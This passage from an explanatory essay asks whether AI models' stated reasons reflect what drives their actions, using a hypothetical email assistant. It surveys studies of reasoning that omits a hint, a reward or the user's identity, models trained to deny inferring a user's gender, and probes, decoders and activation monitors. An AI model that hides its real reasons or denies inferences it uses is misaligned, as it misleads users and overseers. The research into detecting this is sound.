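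In a hypothetical test, the assistant drafts the email in 80 of 100 runs when the user model includes "Ruth is overloaded." Without that sentence, but with the same calendar, edit history and instructions, it drafts the email in 76 of 100.

The disclosed reason therefore explains little. Unless the sentence sometimes discourages drafts, only about four of the 80 drafts depended on it, and Ruth would probably have got hers anyway. Even those four could be due to chance, since the results from 100 runs of each version would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from about −7 to +15 percentage points. The developer would need roughly 1,700 runs of each version to detect a four-point effect reliably.

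She could then change something else to look for a better explanation. If removing Friday's deadline from the calendar cut the number of drafts to 12, the assistant should tell Ruth about the deadline. This kind of comparison could also serve as the technical test that the EU court's "actually applied" standard lacks.

### Testing written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some assistants show it to the user. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, used the same kind of comparison to check this reasoning. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

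Those models are old now, but a later one could also leave out its reasons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They note that this behaviour was brittle, but in that setting the reward was clearly the cause.

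Zhong and colleagues tested how the user's identity influences Claude. They told Claude that it was talking to one of 280 people, including famous AI researchers, unknown people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks were not directly about the user's identity. In one, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way.

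This confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with famous AI researchers than with ordinary people. The drop was larger for some individuals, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. When she was the user, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Yet in the main experiment, the reasoning explicitly mentioned a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%).

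That percentage overstates the problem. If a name shifts the average by a point or two, it may have made no difference in most trials, and leaving out an irrelevant fact doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. The hint experiment avoids this problem by counting only the answers that changed. Zhong and colleagues also had only summaries of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, which could have left out a brief mention of the user. Still, the larger shifts were far outside the normal variation between users, and someone reading the reasoning would rarely have learned of them. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models, and the newer ones generally mentioned the user less often, though the shifts in behaviour persisted.

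The results were different when the researchers told models that the user worked in AI alignment, without naming anyone. The models mentioned the user much more often in their reasoning, and switching off the reasoning weakened the change in behaviour much more than it did with recognised names. This suggests that an assistant that writes "Ruth is overloaded" before deciding may leave a better record of its reasons than one that only picks up cues from her edit times. But nobody has tested this with overload, and an assistant that writes down its inference could still use cues it doesn't write down.

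Ruth could also ask the assistant whether it has concluded that she is overloaded. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) distinguishes direct questions, such as "What is my race?", from indirect ones, such as asking for books about people from the user's background. Safety training may stop a model from answering the direct question even when a guess about the user shapes its recommendations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to tailor their answers to the user's gender while denying that they knew it, and found that readings of the models' internal activity could still help reveal the gender. An assistant's claim to have no such information is therefore weak evidence that it isn't using an inference.

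### When the model can infer it again

The comparison between 80 and 76 drafts has a gap. Removing "Ruth is overloaded" from the user model leaves the midnight edits and cancelled lunches in view, so the model may simply draw the same conclusion again. The developer can check by hiding those records too. These further invented results show how two quite different assistants could produce the same 80 and 76:

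| Stored sentence | Edits and lunches | Drafts if the model infers overload again | Drafts if Friday's deadline is the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Visible | 80 | 80 |
| Removed | Visible | 76 | 76 |
| Present | Hidden | 75 | 78 |
| Removed | Hidden | 15 | 75 |

In the third column, overload drives the draft, and either the stored sentence or the raw records are enough to produce it. Ruth's correction would have no effect unless it also stopped the model from making the inference again. In the last column, overload hardly matters.

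Hiding the records isn't a perfect test either, because the edits also show how much of the report Ruth has left to write. To change only the inference, the developer would have to alter it inside the model.

### Dashboards that read the model directly

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates something from those numbers, such as the user's age. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to build a dashboard for an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B. The dashboard appeared beside the chat and showed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change an estimate and see how the answers changed.

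Participants in a small study appreciated the dashboard, and it made them more aware of biased answers. Its controls also let users roughly test whether an estimate affects the answers, which a memory page that only lists facts doesn't allow. If someone asks for holiday ideas, lowers the estimate of her status and gets suggestions for cheaper trips, she has evidence that the estimate affects the advice.

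The probes have to measure the right thing, though. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared probes fitted to artificial examples, in which a cue about the user appeared at the start of the message, with probes fitted to natural conversations. They scored each probe with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies each possible answer and has a maximum of 1. The ranges cover three open models:

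| Probe fitted to | Tested on artificial cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations, using their compressed representation | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

A developer who tested a dashboard only on messages like "Hi! I'm a woman" would think it nearly perfect, but it could fail in ordinary use because most people don't begin by describing themselves. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant one, and even the better probes are far from perfect there.

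To build the better probes, the researchers first give a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as income, education and emotional state (one option is "stressed"). They vary the order of the options, average the probabilities the model assigns to each, and call these averages the model's beliefs. Then they compress the model's activations after the conversation into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model, which isn't given the conversation. They adjust the compression until the second copy's answers are as close as possible to the first's. Those 128 numbers are the second copy's only source of information about the user.

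The researchers can then change the numbers as well as read them. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing them from one value of an attribute towards another, such as from male to female, changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, compared with 21% when the same technique was applied to the original activations and 13% for a random push of the same size. The advantage over the original activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. Changing the numbers also affected what the models wrote, such as a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

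The developer could come close to the test she needs by leaving Ruth's calendar, edits and instructions alone, changing "stressed" to "neutral" inside the model, and counting the drafts. But when Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in Llama, 37% of the answers about other attributes changed too. If the drafts stopped, it might be because the model's answer about Ruth's education had also changed. To rule this out, the developer would have to check whether the model's answers about other attributes had changed, and whether equally large changes to unrelated attributes also stopped the drafts.

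The readings also have limits. A multiple-choice question makes the model choose an answer about stress even if stress played no part in its reply. The dashboard can show only the attributes its designers included, and "overloaded" wasn't one of them. Many readings may also be close to a default. The average user in this study was classified as male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral, mostly with low confidence, so a reading of "male" for Ruth might reflect that default rather than anything about her.

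A model's inferences about a user are also hard to locate inside the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gave a model a fact about a user and asked it to write the summary box of an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The inferences were not at any fixed position in the text the model had processed, so they were difficult to read.

A decoder is a second model trained to report what the activations contain, without relying on one simple formula per attribute. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, found that their decoder did this better than the model did when asked directly. The decoder also worked in new contexts and predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its internals. The researchers were concerned about cases that a list of demographic traits would miss, such as a chatbot that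 infers its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears.

### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of attributes. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another is used to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction more accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained systems captured roughly 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

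Researchers used the method to trace an odd reply to an inference about a user. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka in an English message and got a reply in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had treated the user as a native Russian speaker even before "vodka" appeared. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers later found the likely source in the training data, where some prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not.

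This is good evidence that an inference the model never mentioned drove its reply, and the user could not have found it on a memory page. But the researchers changed a word in the message, not the inference itself, so the causal test is incomplete. In other examples, they changed the model's internal content. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into an activation and inserted the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. A developer could try the same with Ruth's assistant by changing "overwhelmed by work" to "enjoying a late night" in the description and seeing whether the draft still appears.

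The descriptions also contain made-up details. A description might say that a text mentions a particular king when it mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could check only claims about the text, since nobody can look up what a model has inferred. If Ruth read that the draft was prompted by "a cancelled lunch with Marta" and she knew no Marta, she would reasonably distrust the rest of the description. A raw description is therefore a poor substitute for an evidence link to the records.

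In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, and now favours research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. This makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, recommend their descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods.

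The same approach could help a provider find unfaithful explanations. The provider could generate descriptions for a sample of drafts, flag drafts whose descriptions repeatedly mention something the stated reason omits, and check each suspicion with a causal test. This is much safer than showing the descriptions directly to Ruth. Outside auditors would need access to the model's internals to do the same, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

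Developers can also make faithfulness easier to achieve by splitting the assistant in two. One component would read the calendar and edits and write "overloaded, 0.78". The other would receive only that output and the deadline, then decide whether to draft an email. The second component could not infer overload again from the edits, so removing the first component's output would fairly test its effect. But the second component would also miss useful details, such as a note that the client had already agreed to wait.

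### Does showing activations help people?

Accurate readings are of little use to Ruth if she can't interpret them. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display with 246 people. The display showed the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, rather than its inferences about the user. Each participant read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its traits, then talked to it for ten minutes and rated its traits again. Some had no display, some saw a chart based only on the instructions, and others saw a chart that changed with every message.

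People who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the model's internal scores than people who saw none, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. The changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. Only people who saw no chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although their predictions were no better.

But the researchers judged people's ratings against the same internal scores that the charts displayed, so someone who copied the chart would do well even if the scores were a poor guide to what the chatbot wrote. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy one reading because they had to judge the whole conversation. That is fair, but the scores still aren't an independent measure of behaviour. One participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy. The study counted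 this as a large error because the internal score was negative throughout, although the replies read as supportive.

For Ruth, a better measure would be whether the disclosure helps her predict what the assistant does next. Researchers could show one group "overloaded, 0.78" and another nothing, then ask both whether the assistant will draft an email, mute a colleague or stay silent. They could then compare the predictions with its actions. If the disclosed inference had little to do with those actions, even people who fully understood it would predict them no better than those shown nothing.

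### Whether the inference is stable

An assistant could report exactly the inference it used and still have reached it more or less by chance. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash give the same assessment of a caller when they receive the same call-centre conversation again. Only 31 of the 213 measures, or 15%, met the criteria for reliability.

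They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores differ between conversations but hardly at all between repeated assessments of the same one. They also distinguish a single score from an average of several. If *r* is the reliability of a single score, the reliability of an average of *k* scores is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single score has a reliability of 0.4, an average of ten scores would have a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. A measure can therefore be useful for studying patterns across many conversations and still be too unstable to guide an assistant's next action. Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that systems that adapt in real time should not use unstable individual scores as indicators of a user's state.

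Suppose the assistant assessed the same two weeks of Ruth's records five times and got scores of 0.78, 0.52, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.69. With a threshold of 0.6, it would draft the email three times and do nothing twice. If it happened to act on the first score, "overloaded, 0.78" would be a faithful disclosure, but Ruth would learn more from "three of five assessments suggested that you are overloaded".

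The models in this study are no longer the best available, and a caller's voice is different evidence from a calendar. Some assessments are also much more stable. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures, with intraclass correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 over ten repetitions. But a model may have read a lot about public figures, while it has only two weeks of records about Ruth. Developers need to test each kind of inference on the data their own assistant uses.

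Repeatability doesn't make an inference correct, either. A system could consistently mistake people who like to stay up late for overloaded workers, so developers would still have to check its conclusions against users' own accounts.

Because its assessments are unstable, an assistant should save the inference, its score and the evidence when it acts, and use that record to explain the action later. Suppose Ruth asks on Thursday why it wrote Tuesday's draft. If the assistant answers by assessing her records again, it may get 0.52 and tell her that it doesn't consider her overloaded. It would be reporting the new assessment honestly but giving her the wrong explanation for the draft.
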